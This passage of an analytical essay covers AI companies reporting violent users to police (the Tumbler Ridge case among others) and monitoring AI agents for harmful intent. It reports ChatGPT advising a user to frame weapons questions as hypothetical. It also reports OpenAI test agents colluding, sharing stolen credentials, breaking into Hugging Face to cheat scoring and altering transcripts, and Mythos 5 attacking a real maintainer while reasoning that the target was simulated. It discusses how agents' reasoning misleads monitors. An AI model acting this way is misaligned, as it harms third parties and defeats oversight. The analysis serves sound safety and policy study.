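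Even if some planners leave, monitoring can still find planners who stay. In the earlier example, the monitor and its reviewers found 891 of 1,000 planners. If a fifth of the planners left, they would find about 713, and precision would fall from about 8% to just under 7%, assuming that innocent users stayed. The loss would be more serious if the most dangerous people left, which is plausible because careful planners probably think more about being caught than impulsive people do.

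A ban also pushes users to other companies, much more directly than the fear of being watched does. The next company may know nothing about the conversations that led to the ban.

### When deterrence is the aim

Monitoring is meant to deter some people. If a man planning a shooting doesn't ask ChatGPT about locks and guards because he fears being reported, the monitor has worked without flagging anyone. A fall in questions about weapons can therefore include both harm prevented and lawful research lost, and traffic figures alone don't distinguish the two. But because so few people plan attacks, nearly all of a large fall would come from innocent people.

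Supporters of monitoring can also point out that people haven't abandoned chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 24% of American adults said they used chatbots daily, and the share who had used ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023. This is good evidence that monitoring hasn't driven most people away from ChatGPT, but weak evidence about whether they avoid certain topics, because someone who uses it every day for recipes may still not tell it about his violent thoughts.

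A clear, narrow rule might deter fewer lawful users than a vague one. If chilling effects come partly from uncertainty, as Schauer argued, the novelist would have less reason to worry about a rule that covers only stated plans to attack a real target. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs that make ChatGPT more cautious, so she can't tell whether her chapter contains them. Defining those signs would also help people planning violence avoid them, but a company could publish its conditions for calling the police without revealing how its monitor detects when they are met.

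Vague duties on companies could have a similar effect. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to interrupt conversations in which users express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. In an Epoch Times opinion piece, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group campaigning against the bill, argues that its unclear obligations will push companies to over-report and users to censor themselves. He offers no data, but the banks' experience with suspicious activity reports makes his point about companies believable. Canadians seem to prefer a narrower duty. In a poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 32% wanted AI companies to report anything "potentially illegal", while 45% favoured a more limited requirement.

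Evidence that clear rules deter lawful speech less than vague ones is mixed. After Germany introduced a law on removing illegal posts from social media, researchers found slightly more deleted comments on ten public Facebook pages but no other sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 Hong Kong residents found that the city's far broader national security law had no direct effect on what they said on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they also guarded their privacy more closely and became more politically active. People may not admit to self-censorship in a survey under such a law, so the survey is weak evidence that vagueness does no harm.

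A clear rule can also frighten people if it requires a call to the police. Edwards linked more homicides to the mandatory laws, which gave therapists the least freedom to keep a patient's secret.

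## When should an AI company tell the police about a user?

An AI company should probably tell the police when a user describes a believable plan to hurt real people, even if the attack does not seem imminent. OpenAI had a higher threshold for reporting in June 2025, when it banned a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without reporting her. Eight months later she killed eight people. A report might not have saved anyone, though, because the police already knew a good deal about her.

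### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, the teenager described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Managers decided it did not meet the company's threshold for a police referral. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

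She then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account.

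Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, The New York Times (2026) reported. The first suits also blame the model, GPT-4o, for its part in the attack, according to Michigan Public (2026). Later in September, the government of British Columbia also sued, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will look at the role of AI (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent.

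### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI says it saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the June conversations. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the investigators could have found the threat credible while the managers thought it was not imminent.

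In September 2026 Mother Jones reported, without disclosing its sources, that OpenAI had shut the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account because she asked for advice on mass-killing scenarios targeting a famous shopping mall. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the report. If the report is right, OpenAI knew that she was asking about a real place, though not the one she attacked.

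The most alarming chats reportedly came from the second account. ChatGPT advised her to leave out real locations and present her questions as fictional or hypothetical. After she added the word "hypothetically" to a prompt, it described how deadly a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. OpenAI had these conversations on its systems but says it did not connect them with her until after the shooting. They are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but little help in judging whether its managers decided reasonably in June, because she had not written them yet.

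OpenAI also lacked facts that other people had. She had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. A hospital had once held her against her will. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, although the authorities said she used different guns in the attack.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June decision. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed and had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It is also challenging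 an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It seems to have been more open with the police, since the RCMP said in September that every company it had asked for information had complied.

### Were the June conversations an attempt?

The user's conversations, which were all OpenAI had, would almost certainly not have counted as a criminal attempt under any of the tests that courts have used. Words alone would rarely be enough. Even if she did ask about a real mall, typing questions about a building is very different from walking around it looking for the exits. Canadian law, which would have applied to her, also does not treat mere preparation as an attempt.

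Later reports describe conduct closer to a crime. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her how to improve it. Making equipment for a crime can be a substantial step toward committing it if the equipment has no lawful use. *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack. If the charge is true, the plan was a criminal conspiracy before the shooting. But nobody has reported that OpenAI knew about the device or the man when it banned her.

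The law of attempt sets too high a bar for a referral. It determines when the state may punish someone, whereas a company makes a referral so that the police can find out more, and the police look into tips about people who have committed no crime. The tests for attempt still help predict what the police could have done after a call in June. They could have visited her, spoken to her mother and asked about guns, but they probably could not have charged her with attempted murder.

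### The old threshold and the new one

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a rule that its reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, the company described the threshold as an imminent and credible risk of such harm, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*.

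O'Leary wrote in a letter of 26 February 2026 that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI still says that the risk must be imminent and credible, but it has changed what evidence reviewers can use. If a user describes a shooting but never mentions a date, a reviewer can now treat the violence as possibly imminent because of other signs, such as growing despair or questions about how to get a gun. The reviewer is filling in what the user left out, so the referral depends more on inferred intent than before.

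The June account does not seem to meet even the new criteria if "imminent" means soon, because the attack was eight months away and she may not have decided on it yet. Perhaps the conversations were more alarming than OpenAI's public statements suggest. Otherwise, the company now uses "imminent" so loosely that users can learn very little from the word about when it will report them.

The revision may also have come before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported the shooter's before the attack. The letter does not mention any such check. Rechecking old bans whenever the threshold changes seems an obvious precaution, since the people behind those accounts may still be dangerous.

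### When companies did call the police

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, he recorded her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun.

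OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to the police in Florida, who arrested him. His employer dismissed him while he was free on $100,000 bail. His lawyer said he had never owned any guns. He pleaded guilty, and the court gave him eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

This is about as clear as a referral can be, because he gave a target, a method and a deadline, but the most frightening part of his messages may have been false. The guilty plea shows that he committed a crime, not that he would have killed her, though few people would want OpenAI to have waited to find out.

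The case of the Brazilian farmer is less settled, because he denies guilt. Rijo found that OpenAI nonetheless linked to a news report about him to support its claim that referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". An arrest is weak evidence that a plot existed. The farmer's lawyer also complains that investigators received only his client's side of the chats, and that complaint deserves an answer. If ChatGPT had suggested part of the plan, or if the farmer had said he was writing a story and it had responded accordingly, its replies would be important evidence for the defence.

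Anthropic made two known reports within about six weeks. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic banned the user and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The user told a local newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

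The other report led to the arrest of the Florida woman who said she used Claude as a diary. Early one Saturday morning she wrote that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. Even if she thought nobody would read her messages, the police had good reason to ask her about the gun.

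| User | Target | Weapon | Timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Reportedly a famous mall | Guns | None reported | Ban, no referral, eight people killed in February 2026 |
| Florida man, March 2026 | Former girlfriend | Guns he claimed to own | By the end of the month | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer, 2026 | His son and police officers | None reported | None reported | 54 days in custody, denies guilt |
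| San Francisco man, August 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | A rifle he claimed to own | None reported | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Florida woman, autumn 2026 | A sheriff's office | A gun she claimed to own | None reported | Felony charge |

In every case that a company reported, the user had allegedly named a person or an institution, so none of these cases tests the more flexible part of OpenAI's criteria, which covers users who never say whom they want to hurt. Reviewers are most likely to misjudge these users, who are also less likely to appear in the news if the police visit them, find nothing and leave.

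Anthropic's delay of nearly four days, over a weekend, is hard to reconcile with an emergency. If there was no emergency, it is unclear what standard Anthropic was applying. Brinsa points out that its policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides or what threshold they use. The alleged target was also Anthropic's own chief executive. Any employer would call the police about that, so the case is a poor guide to how Anthropic treats threats against strangers.

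### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has published only one count of its referrals, which was over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no number of users or conversations to compare the figure with.

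ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring, so OpenAI reported roughly one in every four million of them that quarter. Whatever its written criteria, OpenAI was very selective in practice. If one user in a million were planning violence, as in the earlier invented example, there would be about 800 planners, and OpenAI would have reported only about a quarter of them even if every referral were correct.

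The number may be low because few users seem dangerous, because OpenAI applies its flexible criteria cautiously, or because reviewers cannot read everything they should. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If that is the reason, hiring more reviewers would make more difference than changing the threshold.

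Referrals are separate from the emergency requests that governments send to OpenAI. OpenAI reported that it received ten of these requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It reported receiving 28 in the first half of 2026. The company made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, so it now seems to start far more of these urgent exchanges than the police do.

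OpenAI also sees much less of what happens on its business accounts, and a referral threshold has no effect on conversations that nobody reads. Mother Jones reported in April that more than nine million people used ChatGPT under enterprise plans, whose terms largely keep their conversations from the company. One expert in threat assessment, which means judging whether someone who has caused alarm is likely to become violent, described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at work.

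### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else. An important exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told his therapist at the university that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who held the patient briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her.

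Her family sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim or call the police. Lior writes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that most US states now recognise some version of this duty.

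Lior, a legal scholar, sees an appealing argument for extending the duty to AI companies. Like therapists, they learn about threats that nobody else knows of and are in a position to warn someone. They also owe their users much weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists owe their patients, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their other obligations. The second point seems less convincing because, although weak privacy law makes disclosure easier, a user who confided in ChatGPT may feel just as betrayed as a patient would.

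Therapists and AI companies are in very different positions. A therapist has dozens of patients, is trained to judge them and can ask another question next week, while an OpenAI reviewer reads a stranger's conversation and usually cannot talk to that person. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, adds that therapists are licensed and held to strict professional standards (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). Bryan Choi, of the University of Colorado, told the same outlet that a chatbot does not currently have the "special relationship" with a user that makes a therapist responsible. Without that relationship, it is hard to hold a company liable just for failing to call the police.

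OpenAI's position in June 2025 was closer to a therapist's than to that of a company that never looks at its users' chats, because its staff had read the conversations, discussed the danger and decided what to do. But a duty that depends on actual knowledge could lead companies to monitor chats less, as Lior warns, because they cannot be liable for ignoring a threat they never saw.

Even a duty identical to the one in *Tarasoff* might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. That duty protects an identifiable victim, and the only target reported from the June chats is a mall. OpenAI had no known reason to warn the shooter's mother or the school. At most it could have called the police, as the therapist of Tarasoff's killer did.

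The lawsuits also differ from *Tarasoff* because they allege that ChatGPT made things worse, whereas the therapist had not told his patient how to kill anyone. If a court finds that ChatGPT gave the attacker useful tactical advice, OpenAI could be liable for that advice whether or not it had a duty to report her. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, takes roughly this view. He doubts the value of mass monitoring, but told Mother Jones that a company should be liable if its product encourages people to do harm.

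### What American law lets a company disclose

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits when companies can share their users' messages, but makes an exception when a provider reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) explains that this exception allows AI companies to tell the police about a threat but does not clearly require them to. Companies must, however, report any images of child sexual abuse they find, although they do not have to look for them.

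OpenAI's threshold resembles the emergency exception, and lawyers may have had the exception in mind when they chose the word "imminent". If so, the threshold partly reflects what a company can safely disclose, and treating it as a considered view of when someone is dangerous would be a mistake. The law also lets companies share messages with the user's consent. Companies usually claim this consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether agreeing to a policy few people read is real consent.

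On 3 December, a judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which covers messages a provider holds, applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. The judge was deciding only whether to unseal documents, so other courts may disagree. But if the Act does not apply, OpenAI does not need its emergency exception to report users. As far as that law is concerned, the company could report them on much weaker evidence, and users would have lost a protection that many of them probably assumed they had.

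### Reasons to report sooner

Threat assessors often find, after a shooting, that several people each knew something worrying but nobody combined the information. OpenAI knew of the conversations about gun violence, and the police knew about the fire and had once removed guns from the house. Either set of facts might have looked manageable to someone who didn't know the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company refers 10,000 users to the police, of whom 100 are planning violence. The police check their records and find 119 users from homes where officers have previously removed guns. Of these, 20 are planning violence and 99 are not. The chance that someone in this group is planning violence is therefore about 17%, compared with 1% among all the referred users and about 0.8% among the rest. The police can visit only those 119 users, though they will miss the other 80 who are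 planning violence. The company could not have narrowed the list this way because it does not have the records.

Requiring imminence also rules out intervening when there is most time to help. In April 2025 a man allegedly opened fire at Florida State University. According to his chat logs, about three minutes beforehand he asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, and it told him. By then the danger was imminent, but no reviewer could have read the message and reached the police in time. He had earlier mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. A teenager in Finland who stabbed three girls had used ChatGPT for nearly four months while he prepared. In cases like these, anyone who intervenes has to do so in the weeks before an attack seems imminent.

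A ban alone can be worse than doing nothing, because the company loses sight of a user who may now feel rejected. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. That may be unfair to the staff who argued over the ban, but it roughly describes the ban's effect. If OpenAI thinks a user is too dangerous to have an account, it should at least ask whether anyone else needs to know.

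### Reasons to wait

Readers of the June conversations now know that the user went on to kill, but OpenAI's managers had to choose a rule for every account that looked like hers, and most of those users presumably hurt nobody. If there were 1,000 such accounts and one belonged to a future killer, each user had a 0.1% chance of attacking. In the earlier example, a police visit was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 1%, assuming that visits stop one planner in ten. The real number of similar accounts is therefore one of the most important facts about the case, and OpenAI has not published it.

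The police may not know what to do with a report either. Officers let Tarasoff's killer go, and police returned the guns they had taken from the house in Tumbler Ridge. German told Mother Jones that there are "many cases" in which law enforcement did not react appropriately to a report. The provincial government's claim about one telephone call depends on the RCMP acting on it and on that action still mattering eight months later. If the two guns that the attacker took from her home on the day of the shooting were already there in June, officers might have found them on a visit, though they had been to that house before.

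Errors will also affect some groups more than others. Sharma worries that biases in monitors' training data will lead them to flag the ordinary speech of minority groups more often. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one that is likely to lead to harm. Human reviewers help, but they see the same text. Reporting may also discourage some people from confiding violent thoughts, as Edwards's uncertain findings about therapists suggest.

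These are good reasons not to send armed officers to someone's door over an angry conversation, but weaker reasons not to let a trained person check whether the user has guns or a history of violence. In the invented example, though, even that check means giving the police the private conversations of 9,900 innocent people, which the police may keep.

The right threshold therefore depends on who receives the report. A company can reasonably report earlier to a team that includes mental health specialists and usually starts with a conversation than to a police force that usually starts with an arrest. After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada direct points of contact with Canadian police. These should make it easier to learn what happens to a referral there than in Brazil, where the information about the farmer went through the FBI and a government ministry before his arrest.

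## Should an AI agent be stopped for what it appears to intend?

A company should usually pause an AI agent that appears to be preparing something harmful, even if it has done no harm yet. A pause punishes nobody, and its main drawback is delay. Recognising the preparation is harder than justifying the pause, because an agent's written reasoning can make a real attack look like part of an exercise. In July 2026, a model attacked a stranger's software project while describing the stranger as a simulated character.

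### What an agent can intend

People disagree about whether software can intend anything, but a monitor only needs a definition that fits behaviour. Hal Ashton adapts the legal idea in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2022). On his account, an agent directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently
- it is able to observe or infer the result
- by its own estimate, its action could cause the result
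- it aims at the result

Ashton also defines means-end intent, which covers results an agent brings about to reach a further aim, and oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent does not aim for but foresees as almost certain.

Nobody can simply look up what a language model aims at. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, therefore define intention by comparing the agent's choice with an alternative. Suppose an agent chose action *a* and could have chosen *b*. It intended outcome *X* if *b* would have been at least as good for it, provided *X* was going to happen anyway:

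*V*(*b*, with *X* guaranteed) ≥ *V*(*a*)

Here *V* is how well the agent expects to do by its own measure of success. *X* must also contain nothing unnecessary, so an outcome that makes no difference to the comparison does not count as intended.

For example, an agent gets 10 points if an update is installed on a server. Restarting the server will install it, but the agent will lose 1 point and a customer will be disconnected. Restarting therefore scores 9 points and waiting scores 0. If the update were going to install itself anyway, waiting would score 10 and the agent would not restart, so it intends to install the update. If the customer were going to be disconnected anyway, waiting would still score 0 and the agent would still restart, so the disconnection is a side effect.

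Now suppose the server has room for only one user, and the agent restarts it to take the customer's place. If the customer were about to disconnect anyway, the agent could wait and still score 10. This time the agent intends the disconnection, as a means of getting that place. The command is the same in both cases, and the customer loses the same work. Ashton would say that the agent obliquely intended the disconnection even in the original case, if it was almost certain that this would happen.

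The difference matters most after a monitor blocks the restart. An agent whose goal is the update can wait until the customer has finished, but one whose goal is the customer's place may look for another way to get it. Whoever reviews the alarm should then check what else the agent has tried.

Ward and colleagues applied their definition of intent to language models by changing the situation and checking whether the model's choice changed. A monitor can't do that while an agent is working, so it has to act on some outward sign.

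### Which reasons for waiting still apply

Several of the law's reasons for waiting concern what people deserve, and these do not apply to software. For example, Duff's objection to convicting the man at the wardrobe does not apply to pausing an AI agent, because a pause convicts nobody. Nobody has settled whether AI systems have moral status. If some do, their interests would count too, though a pause would probably be one of the milder things to do to them.

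The chance that an agent will change its mind matters because it affects how often a monitor's alarms are correct. An agent may draft a dangerous command, notice the problem and drop it. A monitor that stops every agent that drafts such a command will interrupt many that would have corrected themselves.

Uncertain evidence is still a reason for caution, though a weaker one. Suppose a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a programmer's time and a correct one saves 100 hours of repairs. By the rule for weighing false alarms against missed harm, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 0.17%, or one in 600, though few people would want the police to arrest someone when the chance of harm is that low.

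Some pauses are much more harmful than others. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable, and pausing one that is defending a network may let an attacker in. Operators should decide beforehand where such agents can safely stop. Frequent false alarms can also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. Even if an agent has no privacy of its own, its records can include its user's letters or medical files, so reading them still intrudes on the user's privacy.

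### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of intent. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested how much this helps. They gave nine language models control of a computer and told each one to carry out 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a hidden user account. Four models then served as monitors, judging at each step whether the task was malicious. Averaged over the nine agents, they caught these shares of the tasks:

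| Monitor | With the agent's reasoning | From actions alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 65% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 58% |

In one task, an agent copied a user's pictures into another folder. People do the same when they make a backup, and a monitor that had access only to the agent's commands did not flag it. A monitor that also had access to the agent's reasoning flagged the copying, because the reasoning showed that the agent was supposed to move the pictures stealthily.

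The comparison probably makes the reasoning look more useful than it was. The monitors that read the reasoning also saw the agent's original instructions, which often described something openly malicious. Tian and colleagues measured only the share of malicious tasks each monitor caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. All of these models are also old now.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One agent was instructed to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. The monitor that read the agent's reasoning classified this as a legitimate stress test, while the monitor that saw only the commands flagged it. When the agent was Mistral Large 2, all four monitors caught less with the reasoning than without it. Training an agent against the intentions it reveals can make those intentions less visible without removing them.

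### Forbidden actions and predicted breaches

A monitor can also look for forbidden actions, as the classifier in Claude Code does. Anthropic keeps Claude's explanations from this classifier so that a plausible excuse cannot affect its decisions. The company reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

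Even a 0.4% false-block rate per action adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task without interrupting anyone.

Anthropic also ran a much larger search after some of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from inside the company, for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, which is acceptable when software searches old records but would be unworkable if people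 had to read the transcripts or if each flag halted some work.

A monitor can also act on a forecast that an agent will break a rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A rule that an agent must never make a large payment without a person's authorisation could look like this:

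□(large payment → authorised)

The box means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". A language model labels what happens at each step, such as whether the agent has made a large payment. Ordinary software then checks whether the whole sequence still complies. Splitting the work this way let small models match or beat much larger ones that had to judge the entire record alone.

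The monitor can estimate risk by sampling possible continuations. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment in seven of 20 samples, the estimated risk is 35%. The monitor can then change what the agent reads or replace its next action. Alamdari and colleagues found that this significantly reduced rule violations while largely preserving the agents' performance.

This method treats an honest mistake and a deliberate breach alike, which is sensible if the only response is to prevent the payment. But it covers only harms that someone has written a rule against, and it depends on correct labels. The rule "Never attack anyone outside the exercise" is easy to write as a formula, but applying it requires a model to classify correctly who is outside the exercise.

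### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents gave several days of warning before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, so they expect some errors in their account.

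OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could contact one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to an internal software store, where agents are already leaving each other messages |
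| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI pauses a number of evaluations, investigates and restarts |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, and more than 50 join the main one within hours |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |

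About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring system would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that system. OpenAI did not check their methods, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

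By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agents intended the break-in as a means of learning about the scoring. They would presumably have had no reason to attack if they were going to learn about it anyway. Any harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, though that would not have made it less serious for its staff.

OpenAI had good reason to stop the agents on 8 July. It had meant to keep them apart, so the messages between them were enough to show that something was wrong, without anyone guessing what the agents would do next. Nobody could have inferred an intention to attack Hugging Face that evening, because the agents probably had no such plan yet. The case for stopping them became overwhelming on 10 July, when they were sharing another company's credentials. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the credentials were materials with no lawful use in the circumstances.

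A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would also have had fairly plain evidence of intent. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others cheat. The record of their actions was slightly less reliable, because agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts while testing whether they could.

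An operator could also have stopped every agent on the message board without identifying the dangerous ones. Chicago's police list was unfair partly because it rated people by whom they had been arrested with. Pausing an agent because of its associates, though, wastes some computing time but does not obviously wrong anyone. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and it would have lost little from a pause.

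A pause gives people time to find out what went wrong, but it achieves little if they restart before fixing it. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July, replaced the software store and wiped the old messages, but agents were messaging each other again within about a day of the restart.

### The attack at the UK AI Security Institute

The agents' reasoning was a much worse guide in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs by its model Mythos 5.

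In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The Decoder reported that the episode lasted 34.5 hours and that the maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. UK AISI discovered the attack because its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, but by then the agent had already targeted a real person. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and contained the incident within about an hour.

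*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out why the model attacked. The replays began from the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the code. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

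With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section explicitly prohibiting the attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred it, although the three remaining runs are still alarming. These figures include runs in which the model only prepared an attack, so they overstate how often it would have carried one out.

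Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models did and what they said depended on the question. The gap was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real.

A monitor that looked for reasoning about harm would have missed many of these attacks, because the agent explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued badly. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported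 the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the same problem in the company's own incidents. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of those incidents because the model justified its actions in its reasoning. A monitor should therefore check an agent's excuse against the evidence. It could also question a separate copy of the model directly, since the replays suggest that a model may judge an attack more accurately when it isn't in the middle of one. This wouldn't be fully reliable, because Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer until it had several clarifications.

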